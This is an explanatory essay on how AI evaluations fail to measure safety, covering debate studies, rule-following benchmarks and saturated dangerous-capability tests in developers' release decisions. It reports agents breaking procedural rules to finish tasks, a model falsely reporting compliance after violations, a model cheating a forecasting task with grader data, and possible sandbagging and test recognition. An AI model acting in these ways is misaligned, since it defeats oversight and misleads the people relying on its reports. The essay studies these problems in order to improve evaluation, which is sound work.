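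*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) tested how a different ratio behaved as its denominator approached zero. The ratio became undefined, while the plain difference remained stable. Setting a minimum for the denominator kept the ratio finite but made it depend on the minimum chosen. The paper therefore uses the difference as its main measure and the adjusted ratio only for rankings within a study.

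Another solution is to exclude tasks with small gaps. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) calculates performance gap recovered only for tasks on which the strong model leads the weak one by at least four standard errors. If the models scored 90% and 92%, a test would need about 6,500 items to meet that standard. The remaining results are more reliable, but their average covers only tasks on which the weak model has plenty of room to improve.

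### Does debate help strong judges less?

In AI debate, two models argue for different answers to a question and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope this will let people or weaker models supervise systems more capable than themselves. A strong judge might benefit less from debate because it already knows most of the answers, and this ceiling effect would make debate look less useful than it is.

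To measure the benefit of debate, researchers need to know how the judge would have answered without it, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs beforehand. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. Judges who began with less confidence benefited more, possibly because they had more room to improve. But the weaker AI judges didn't improve, so weaker judges don't always gain more.

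*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that judges performed better in debates as their general ability increased. Stronger judges would probably also do better without a debate, so this trend doesn't show how much the debate added.

Studies that compare debate with other methods point in different directions:

- *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which AI advisers resolve their disagreement step by step. It beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but trailed by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. If these differences are larger than the noise, this is a crossover that no change of scale can remove, and it suggests that stronger judges can make better use of debate.
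- *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer. Debate helped significantly in three of five pairings of models, and these were the most capable pairings. It worked when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.
- *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate during training. With a weakened judge, adding a rebuttal raised accuracy almost to the level reached with a normal judge and no rebuttal. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing rebuttals made no measurable difference.

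The result about critics suggests that the benefit can decline for a reason unrelated to ceilings. If the judge improves while the debaters stay the same, the critic eventually has no advantage over the judge and little to add. Researchers who varied only the judge could mistake this decline for a ceiling effect, or a ceiling effect for this decline.

None of these studies compares debate with direct answering across judges of different strengths, so they don't show whether debate's advantage shrinks as judges get stronger. An experiment to test this would have each judge answer the same questions with and without a debate. The questions would need to be hard enough that even the strongest judge scored well below the maximum without debate. The experiment would also have to vary the debaters' ability separately from the judge's.

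## What rule-following scores measure as models grow

Larger models usually score higher than smaller ones on tests of rule-following, but this shows that scaling makes models safer only if three assumptions hold. The higher scores must reflect a stronger tendency to follow rules, not just a better understanding of them. That tendency must persist when following a rule would keep the model from reaching its goal. And the larger model's added abilities must not create new risks, such as the ability to break rules that a smaller model couldn't break if it tried.

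### Four things in one score

Suppose a shop tells its AI agent not to refund more than $500 without a manager's approval, and an evaluator counts how often the agent follows the rule. The count depends on whether the agent understands the rule, for example that it covers two $300 refunds for the same order, and whether it can add up the refunds and look up the approval. Even if the agent can do all this, it may still choose to ignore the rule to please a customer. And if it can't use the refund software, it will never break the rule, whatever it would choose.

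Larger models are usually better at understanding rules and carrying them out, which raises their scores. They are also better at breaking rules, which lowers the score of any model willing to do so. The score can therefore rise or fall with size even when a model's willingness to follow rules, which is what most people mean by safe behavior, stays the same.

A model's behavior can also match a rule without depending on it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of small open models to answer a question only if their chance of being correct exceeded a stated threshold. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of abstentions from 20% to 91%, which resembles obedience to a strict threshold. With the line in place, however, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstentions by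 0.8 points when it should have raised them, so the models were responding to the reply options and hardly at all to the rule. An evaluator can catch this by changing the rule and checking whether the behavior changes with it.

### RuLES and IFEval

Two tests published in 2023 measure rule-following with computer code instead of a human or AI judge. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, RuLES, a set of 14 text scenarios in which a model must follow up to three rules while talking to a user. The rules either forbid something, such as revealing a secret key, or require something, such as giving a fixed reply to a certain message. In the hardest conversations, the user tries simple tricks, such as telling the model that the rule has changed.

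GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly on RuLES, so from the start the benchmark had almost no room to measure improvement in later models. That ceiling applied only to the particular tricks it tested. Mu and colleagues expected stronger attacks to find many failures even in the leading models, and their own automated attack cut the pass rate of Vicuna 7B, a small open model, on prohibitions from 70% to 17%.

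IFEval, by Zhou and colleagues, has 541 prompts with requirements on the form of the answer, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword three times. The average prompt has only 1.5 requirements. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 87.0 on it. The remaining 13 points don't measure ability alone, because the code that checks answers sometimes rejects a correct one, for example when a required phrase contains formatting marks.

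High scores on IFEval also depend on its exact wording. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Dong and colleagues gave models several close variants of each task and credited a model only if it solved all of them. Scores fell by 18% for GPT-5, the most robust model, and by up to 62% for others. IFEval's prompts have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. Researchers now mostly reuse its checkable requirements in harder tests.

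Larger models tend to follow rules better on these tests and their successors, but the pattern is loose. The best open models on RuLES tended to be large, but the versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with safety training did worse than the versions without it. On Qi and colleagues' test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 satisfied 56.3% of requirements and the 8-billion-parameter version satisfied 53.6%, a gain of less than three percentage points for a model almost nine times the size.

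### How rule load separates models

Rule load is the number of rules a model must keep at the same time. Raising it can pull apart models that are almost tied on a single rule. Suppose one model keeps any given rule 99% of the time and another 99.9%. On one rule, they differ by 0.9 percentage points. If errors are independent, the chance of keeping all of *n* rules is the single-rule rate multiplied by itself *n* times:

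chance of keeping all *n* rules = *p*ⁿ

With 100 rules, one model follows all of them 37% of the time and the other 90%. The gap peaks at 70 percentage points with about 255 rules, then narrows as both scores approach zero.

Under these assumptions, a higher load doesn't reveal anything that a large enough single-rule test would miss. Two answers with 100 rules each contain 200 checks, the same number as 200 answers with one rule each. But collecting them takes fewer answers at the higher load, and the all-or-nothing score spreads the models across the middle of the scale.

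Scores spread apart in the same way in experiments with real models. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. When given twenty instructions at once, they followed 60%, 43% and 20% of them, respectively. From sixteen instructions onwards, the confidence intervals no longer overlapped.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while keeping between 10 and 160 rules, such as an exact closing sentence or a list of forbidden words. Code checked every rule. The table shows the share of essays that kept all of them:

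| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The gap between the best and worst models is 35 points with 10 rules, 48 with 20 and 22 with 40. With 80 rules, the models are tied again, this time at the floor, and the test can't rank them from there up to 160 rules. The test therefore separates models only within a limited range of rule counts, and even there it doesn't separate every pair. Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash are two points apart with 10 rules and about seven apart with 20 and 40, differences that are within the noise for 160 essays per model at each number of rules.

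Some failures had little to do with the rules. When the rules were written as prose or a table, Gemini Flash often produced no essay, only a fragment of what looked like its own rule-checking. An all-or-nothing score counts such a fragment the same as a careful essay with one forbidden word.

#### Tests with hundreds of rules or realistic ones

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test that gives a model up to 500 rules. Each rule is a word that the model must include in a business report. With 500 rules, the best of 20 models included 68% of the words. Less than a year later, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported that the latest models did far better in a new run.

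Some models in the original study were nearly flawless up to a critical load and then deteriorated quickly, while others lost accuracy steadily from the start. The ranking of two such models can depend on the load the evaluator picks.

Qi and colleagues' AgentIF tests models on instructions from 50 working agent applications, with an average of 11.9 requirements per instruction. GPT-4o satisfied 58.5% of the requirements. It satisfied every requirement in an instruction 26.4% of the time, and no model did so more than 27.2% of the time. The test did little to separate the models, because twelve of the fifteen satisfied between 53.6% and 59.8% of the requirements, far below the ceiling.

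The result also shows how wrong it can be to assume that errors are independent. If a model had an independent 58.5% chance of satisfying each requirement, it would satisfy twelve at once only 0.2% of the time, compared with the observed 26.4%. The rates differ partly because the instructions vary in length and requirements that don't apply in a given case aren't counted. GPT-4o's failures probably also cluster in the harder instructions.

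### What the load does to each rule

Models follow each rule less reliably in a list of 100 than on its own, but the example with 37% and 90% assumes they follow it equally well. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Harada and colleagues gave models up to ten rules at once. GPT-4o followed a single rule 94% of the time. If it had followed each of ten rules independently at that rate, it would have followed all ten in 54% of its answers, but it did so in only 21%. Its accuracy on each rule had dropped to 85%, which would give 20% if the rules were independent. Almost all of the shortfall therefore came from the lower accuracy on each rule, and very little from errors occurring together.

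A longer list of rules can lower accuracy because the model loses track of them or because some rules make others harder to follow. In a test of coding style, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines under 80 characters in 97% and 99% of cases when that was the only rule, but in 2% and 20% of cases when there were five other style rules. The gap between the models grew from two points to eighteen, but part of the drop in accuracy may have come from the other rules making short lines harder to write.

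#### Kutomanov's measurement

Kutomanov designed a task in which the rules can't interfere with each other. The model copies a meaningless list of words and replaces some of them using a table of rules, each of which names one word and its replacement. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, made 642,430 replacements in 2,958 requests. A statistical model then separated the effect of the number of rules from the effects of text length, the word's place in the answer, the rule's place in the table and the share of words to replace.

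Each doubling of the number of rules lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by 0.43, with a 95% margin of 0.10. Going from one rule to 100 is 6.6 doublings, which costs about 2.9 in log-odds. The table applies this loss to the two models from the example:

| Rules | 99% model, constant accuracy | 99.9% model, constant accuracy | 99% model, with loss | 99.9% model, with loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
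| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 66% | 96% |
| 30 | 74% | 97% | 9% | 78% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | below 0.1% | 18% |

Adding rules still separates the models, but at much lower rule counts. The gap is close to its widest at 30 rules, and by 100 the weaker model has already reached the floor. The stronger model's 18% is very uncertain, because the margin of error on the loss allows anything from about 4% to 41%.

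The 0.43 figure comes from one older model and one artificial task, so it can't be assumed to hold for current models without measuring them. The total loss is probably larger in ordinary prompts, because adding rules usually also lengthens the text and gives the model more to do in each sentence. GPT-4o mini lost far more when it had to replace every word than when it had to replace words only rarely.

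The loss per doubling can also differ between models. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, the three models started level, but by twenty instructions their log-odds had fallen by 2.9, 3.4 and 4.7. A test with many rules therefore measures resistance to load as well as reliability on each rule. Resistance to load matters for an agent with a system prompt of 80 rules, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent would keep one important rule under pressure.

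Marking errors also have a larger effect when an answer must meet many requirements at once. In Harada and colleagues' experiment, 21% of answers met all ten requirements according to code checks, but 66% did according to an AI judge. A judge would only have to overstate the success rate on each requirement by about ten points, 96% instead of 86%, to produce this gap.

### Safety scores that track general ability

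Many-rule tests make scores more informative, but a model could do well on them because it is careful, capable or both. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues raised this problem for safety testing in general. They combined each model's results on several capability benchmarks into a single score and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with this capability score. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

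Higher rule-following scores can reflect a real gain in safety even if they correlate with general ability. A model that is better at recognizing disguised harmful requests may refuse more of them, which makes its users safer. But the score can't show whether the developer's safety work contributed to the gain, or whether an equally capable model with worse intentions would have scored any lower.

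The correlation also varies widely between tests. On RuLES, scores for keeping prohibitions had zero or negative correlation with MMLU (knowledge) and GSM8K (mathematics). Scores for rules that require an action had low to moderate positive correlations with capability benchmarks, between 0.12 and 0.44. This is probably because a model needs competence to perform a required action but can keep a prohibition through incompetence. For example, a model that can't decode a disguised request for a secret key won't reveal the key. The later *PropensityBench* also found almost no correlation between general ability and safety.

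A low correlation between ability and safety scores is weak evidence that the two are unrelated when the safety scores are near a ceiling or floor. If all models score between 98% and 100% on a safety test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with ability. Researchers should check that the safety scores are spread out before interpreting the correlation.

#### A study of conformity

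Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, separated ability from behavior more directly. They gave 12 open models (3 to 72 billion parameters) multiple-choice questions from nine tasks. Each model first answered alone, then saw the question again with the same wrong answer from seven scripted participants. Soffer and colleagues counted conformity only when a model had been right on its own and then switched to the group's answer.

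Counting only the questions a model had solved alone kept small models from looking more conformist just because they give more wrong answers. Size strongly predicted how many questions a model could solve, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation between size and conformity was −0.47, which was not statistically significant. On average, the models conformed on 13.3% of the questions they had solved alone.

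With only 12 models, a correlation of −0.47 between size and conformity is compatible with true values from about −0.8 to slightly above zero, so it doesn't rule out an effect of size. When the models explained their reasoning before answering, conformity fell to 6.7% and its correlation with size strengthened to −0.78, which was significant. The four largest models also conformed so rarely that they had little room to differ from each other.

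Soffer and colleagues conclude that larger models conform less because they can solve more of the tasks. The best evidence is that each model tended to conform most on the tasks that the other models found hardest. Across the 12 models, however, the share of questions a model could solve didn't significantly predict its conformity either. It is safer to conclude that size predicts what a model can do much better than it predicts whether the model gives in to pressure, and that how the model answers can change the result.

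### Rules that block the goal

Most rule-following tests let a model both complete its task and follow the rules. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. In one task, a user asks the model to pay out a research grant and then leaves. The procedure requires two signatures, but the payment has only one. The model can stop and report this, or force the payment through with an option that the procedure reserves for payments returned by the bank.

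There are 97 such scenarios, each in two variants with different names and amounts. In one version the rule appears in an internal document, in another the user states it, and in a control version there is no rule and the same act is allowed. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also ran the two rule versions in a persistent mode, with instructions to keep going until the task was done and up to six automatic messages telling the agent to continue if it stopped early.

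On average, the models broke 32.2% of the rules in documents and 4.7% of those stated by the user. In persistent mode, the figures were 43.6% and 8.5%. The models had rarely overlooked the rule. In 98% of violations of document rules in persistent mode, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used one of the organization's software tools. In 87 of 98 such violations sampled, the agent had written the rule down. Some violations were not deliberate, however. Of 178 that an AI judge classified, 37 happened because the agent ran the forbidden command as a test or by mistake.

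Within two families of models, the larger ones broke document rules more often:

| Model | Did the act when allowed | Broke the document rule | Broke it in persistent mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 86.6% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84.0% | 64.9% | 79.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.8% | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.9% | 59.8% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79.4% | 64.9% | 89.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 93.8% | 2.6% | 5.2% |
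| GLM 5.3 | 94.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Rule-breaking increased most clearly from Gemma 4 12B to 31B, by 16 points without persistence. The five-point difference between the two gpt-oss models could be due to chance. The full GLM model, by contrast, broke slightly fewer rules than the lighter Flash version.

In this study, scaling did not make models keep rules when a goal was at stake, but the results don't show that scaling generally makes models worse. Gemma 4 31B and GLM 5.3 Flash were equally able to carry out the act, each doing so in 93.8% of the control tasks, but one broke the rule in 66.0% of tasks and the other in 2.6%. Differences between developers, probably in how they train their models, mattered far more here than size. The study covers only open models and a single agent program, so leading commercial models may behave differently.

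A larger model could also follow rules more often and still be more dangerous, as Anthropic concluded about Claude Mythos Preview. The few rules that a larger model breaks may be ones that smaller models could not break.

### Counting only the rules a model could have broken

A model that can't break a rule gets the same score as one that can but doesn't. In *Unfinished-Bench*, gpt-oss-20b didn't use any of the organization's software tools in about a fifth of the tasks with document rules, and some of its apparent compliance was a failure to do the task. This problem is worst when the reference model is weak. If it can break a rule in only 2% of scenarios, it will score at least 98%, even if it breaks the rule every time it can. Its more capable successor could then look less safe without being any more likely to break a rule when it can.

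Suppose a small model can carry out the forbidden act in 20% of scenarios and does so in half of those, while a large model can do it in 90% and does so in a fifth of those. The small model breaks the rule in 10% of all scenarios and the large one in 18%. The small model looks safer, although it breaks the rule far more often when it can. If its developer raised its ability to 90% and it still broke the rule in half of the scenarios where it could, it would break the rule in 45% of all scenarios.

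An evaluator can measure willingness separately by counting only the scenarios in which the model could have broken the rule:

conditional violation rate = scenarios in which the model can do the act and breaks the rule / scenarios in which the model can do the act

Soffer and colleagues' restriction to questions that a model had solved alone follows the same logic. For rules, the procedure would be:

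1. Write a control version of each scenario in which the same act is allowed and the task requires it.
2. Run the control several times, with the same tools and the same encouragement to finish as in the real test. Count the model as able if it succeeds at least once.
3. Run the version with the rule, and use the software's logs to decide whether the model broke it. The model's own report is not reliable enough, since Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of 20 violations that a judge examined.
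4. Calculate the rate over the scenarios in which the model was able, and publish how many there were. A model that was never able gets no score instead of a perfect one.
5. Compare two models only on scenarios in which both were able, because the ones a weak model can manage are likely to be the easier ones.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues' published totals give only a range for the conditional rate, because they don't show in which scenarios a model both did the act in the control and broke the rule. Out of 194 tasks, gpt-oss-20b did the permitted act in 124 and broke the document rule in 116 without persistence. Between 46 and 116 tasks must be in both groups, so the conditional rate is between 37% and 94%. For gpt-oss-120b, the same calculation gives 56% to 82%, so either model could have the higher rate.

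The totals are more informative for Gemma. The rate is between 42% and 58% for the 12B model and between 64% and 70% for the 31B model. The ranges don't overlap, so at least in this set of runs, the larger model's greater ability to carry out the act doesn't explain why it broke more rules.

The persistent mode shows why the control has to match the real test. In that mode, gpt-oss-20b broke 159 document rules, but it had done the permitted act in only 124 control tasks. The control clearly underestimated what the model could do, because it ran only once per task and without persistence. Adding the 35 extra tasks to the denominator afterwards would be unfair, since they would count only because the model had broken the rule. Repeating the control under the same conditions as the real test avoids this problem.

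A model can also fail the control because it is too cautious to take an allowed action, or because it recognizes the test and holds back. Someone has to read the failed runs to tell these cases from real inability. Counting only the scenarios where the model passes the control also leaves a smaller sample. If a model passes in 60 scenarios and never breaks the rule in them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its conditional violation rate is about 5%, by the rule of three.

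A developer deciding whether to release a model in its current form still needs the ordinary rate, because the share of all tasks in which the model breaks a rule is closer to the harm users would see. The conditional rate is the better guide to what may happen when a more capable successor, or the same model with better tools, can do what the current model can't.

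## Saturated tests in decisions to release a model

Saturation has opposite consequences for the two kinds of test that developers consult before a release. If a model scores near the maximum on a test of dangerous skills, the developer can no longer cite that test as evidence that the model is harmless, though the score doesn't prove that it is dangerous. A near-maximum score on a behavior test seems to be good evidence of safety, but it may be weaker than it seems.

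### The rule-out argument

A rule-out test is a capability test on which a low score counts as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The argument behind it is short:

1. A model with the dangerous ability would pass the test.
2. This model fails the test.
3. Therefore this model lacks the dangerous ability.

The argument is valid, so any weakness is in its premises. The first premise holds only if the test is easier than the dangerous work and covers something the work requires. Anthropic, for example, uses a set of scaled-down research tasks, reasoning that a model that cannot do most of them could not work as an entry-level researcher there.

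Faulty items undermine this premise, because even a fully capable model would fail them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, just below Anthropic's threshold of 22.5. If a few of these problems have faults like those OpenAI's audit found in the benchmark, they may be why the model missed the threshold. The near miss had no practical effect because Anthropic had already introduced the safeguards tied to the threshold, but such an error could matter elsewhere.

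The second premise requires that the model failed because it lacked the ability, but the software around the model can also cause a failure. In one task, Opus 4.6 sped up low-level code 190-fold with Anthropic's standard software and 427-fold with an experimental version. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work, so the model reached that level only with the experimental software.

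A token limit can have the same effect. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran its cybersecurity tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so the results understate what recent models can do. Models may also refuse a dangerous task or deliberately do badly on it. Anthropic tries to prevent refusals by testing versions without safety training, though such a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused biology tasks.

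#### Why passing proves little

Passing a rule-out test doesn't show that a model has the dangerous ability, because the test is deliberately easier than the real work. A model can also pass by cheating. In one forecasting task, Claude Mythos Preview found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded such runs from the final scores.

A small calculation shows what saturation changes. Suppose an evaluator initially sees a 20% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability, and that 95% of models with the ability would pass the test. By Bayes' rule, the chance after the test depends on how many models without the ability also pass:

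| Models without the ability that pass | Chance of the ability after a fail | Chance of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 44% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, a fail is very reassuring and a pass is a warning. In the second row, almost every model passes, so the evaluator learns nothing from the test. The 20% risk might still be too high to accept, so the developer needs other evidence.

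Some tests also have a rule-in threshold, above which the developer assumes the model has the ability. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out one level of biological risk, scores above 80% as ruling it in, and scores in between as requiring further evaluation. Many rule-out tests have no upper threshold, so there is no agreed consequence when a model passes.

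### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 employees

The system card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows what a developer does when a model passes. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, a model needed additional safeguards if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic." The company had built a set of research tasks to rule this out. The table shows some of them, with results for two Opus models and for Mythos Preview, which followed in April:

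| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 300× | 252× | 190× (427× with experimental software) | 399× |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
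| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 90% | 69% | 66% | 77% |
| Second set of research tasks | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

Several of these tasks have no maximum score and still separate the models clearly. For example, the speed-up in training a language model roughly tripled from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic still calls the tests saturated, because a rule-out test loses its purpose once models pass the threshold, even if scores can rise much further. Akhtar and colleagues measure a different failure, in which tests become less able to distinguish between models.

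No model in the table reached the threshold on the compiler task. If every entry-level researcher could pass that task, this failure alone would be enough for a rule-out. Anthropic did not make this argument, presumably because the threshold represents 40 hours of expert work and a useful junior researcher might fail to reach it too.

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" the thresholds for a straightforward rule-out. It based its decision mainly on qualitative impressions and on a survey that asked 16 technical employees whether the model, given better software and tools, was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

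Anthropic then contacted the five who had given positive answers, some of whom had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. Each of the five either had a different or easier threshold in mind when answering, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The card therefore reports that none of the 16 believed the model could replace a researcher.

The follow-up may well have corrected real misunderstandings. But the card mentions no similar conversations with the 11 who had answered no, and contacting just the five could only lower the number of positive answers. Anthropic had also not decided in advance what survey result would count as crossing the line.

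The survey is useful because employees who use a model every day can see problems that short tasks miss. They reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to manage a week of ambiguous work and to revise its plans when it received new information. Anthropic acknowledged that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model." The decision depended less on the survey because Anthropic also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage, which the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

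### Mythos Preview under a revised policy

Anthropic revised its policy in the same month. The new version puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on regular reports on the overall risk from all the company's models. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than the models in the latest report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how the new model changes that report's analysis. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6 but that catastrophic risks remained low.

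The revised policy makes the comparison with earlier models more important, and a saturated test cannot support that comparison. For example, Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, when it had 30 attempts at each challenge. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 10 attempts at each of 35 challenges. The new model was more reliable, but the test had no harder challenges that could measure how much more it could do.

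Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both had near-perfect Cybench scores, but other tests showed a large difference between them. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably in a test based on the same flaws. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 generally but decided against doing the same with Mythos Preview, largely because of these abilities. Its scaling policy did not require this decision.

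The research tasks were also no longer useful for ruling out a capability, since Anthropic reported that recent models passed all but one of the thresholds. The revised policy had raised the standard well above the old one of an entry-level researcher. A model now crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, for example by doubling its pace.

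Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet this standard, mainly because employees had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. In one of the card's examples of poor judgment, the model optimized some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. The company described its assessment as informed but admitted that the basis was hard to explain to outsiders.

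Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so within three months. At most 5 of 18 answers were positive, compared with 5 of 16 for Opus 4.6 before the follow-up conversations. The survey shows no sign of the "striking leap" Anthropic described in the model's scores. With so few respondents, it could easily have missed a real change, so it is weak evidence either way.

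Anthropic also had evidence from the trend in its models' capabilities, which had recently steepened. The company attributed the change to human research after interviewing the people involved, but could not publish the details. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi pointed out that the trend covers past progress, so it couldn't yet reflect any help Mythos Preview gave researchers.

### What replaced the saturated tests

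By September 2026, Anthropic had stopped running the automated research tasks, and the card for Mythos 5.1 reports no scores on them. In a newer internal test called CoBench, a model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored less, so a test score can again be used to argue that the model lacks this ability.

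Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on CoBench, although employees found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have ended its investigations sooner. If so, the test partly measures persistence, and a capable model could fail it by stopping too early.

On a test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. This is reasonable if nearly every recent model would score as highly, but then a low score shouldn't reassure anyone much either. If a low score lowers the estimated risk, a high score must raise it at least slightly, as the first row of the Bayes table shows.

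#### Thresholds that move

Developers can also respond to a high score by changing the threshold. In April, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. Anthropic conceded that Mythos Preview and many other models already met this threshold if it was read literally, because they made people more productive in general. It said this reading did not match the risks it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. By September, the threshold covered only models that could substitute for scarce human experts.

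The newer wording is clearer and arguably closer to the real danger. But changing a standard after models may have met it makes the final verdict less informative, because readers can't tell how much of the reassurance comes from the new definition rather than the evidence.

The blogger thezvi makes a broader criticism of the card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. According to thezvi, evaluators gather a lot of data, the numbers go up, and the company decides whether the model has crossed a threshold without having said which numbers would have changed its mind. thezvi still thinks most of these decisions have been good, and agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the biological threshold.

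The blogger thezvi rejects the company's conclusion on automated research. The company's policy sets the limit at a doubling of the rate of progress, and thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times the previous rate, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Because the interval includes 2, the estimate neither rules out nor establishes a doubling, so the disagreement is partly about who bears the burden of proof. A precautionary rule would apply the extra safeguards until the company showed that the true figure was below the limit.

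According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in an updated stock-market filing the day after the release that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models, because the policy applies to acceleration that the company observes or expects. The saturated research tasks gave no sign of this change, because models had passed most of the tasks' thresholds months earlier, and after that the tasks could not be used to measure how close the company was to the limit.

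### When a new model inherits a verdict

Developers can avoid some of these problems by comparing a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the threshold for automated research, because it performed worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This conclusion follows if Mythos 5 is below the threshold and the evaluations cover the relevant skills. The argument works even when developers can't use the scores alone to show that a model is below the threshold, as long as the tests can still rank the two models.

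The inference is weaker when the new model is about as capable as the reference model. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi accepts Anthropic's decision to give Opus 5 the same verdicts as the Mythos models, provided that a lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. They could, because the harm a model does depends on how much people can use it as well as on what it can do. thezvi also objects that the autonomy tests remain saturated, with no sign that Anthropic is fixing them.

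If a new model is slightly more capable than the reference model, the verdict on the reference model doesn't automatically apply to it. The evaluator also has to argue that the difference is too small to matter. Repeating that argument with each release can allow gradual drift, like biocreep in drug trials. For example, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 159.5, 160.7 and 162.0 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Each step is well within the margin of error, so no single increase would look decisive.

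Scores on a test of creative biology rose from 0.488 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.524 for Opus 4.5 and 0.603 for Opus 4.6. Biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions. Anthropic thought the test could show whether models were improving but declined to use it for a strong rule-out because, it warned, gradual changes can "mask the crossing of important thresholds."

The same pattern appears in assessments of alignment risk, where Anthropic describes how each new model changes the argument in its latest risk report. thezvi likes the format but worries that, because each change looks minor, the company will keep repeating an old argument after it stops being credible. For Mythos 5.2, several claims in the argument had weakened, and Anthropic replied that its conclusions had more support than they needed. That may be correct, but the weaker claims still leave its conclusions with less support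 to spare. A developer could make this loss visible by restating the whole argument at regular intervals and naming in advance the results that would defeat it.

### Good behavior in a test the model recognizes

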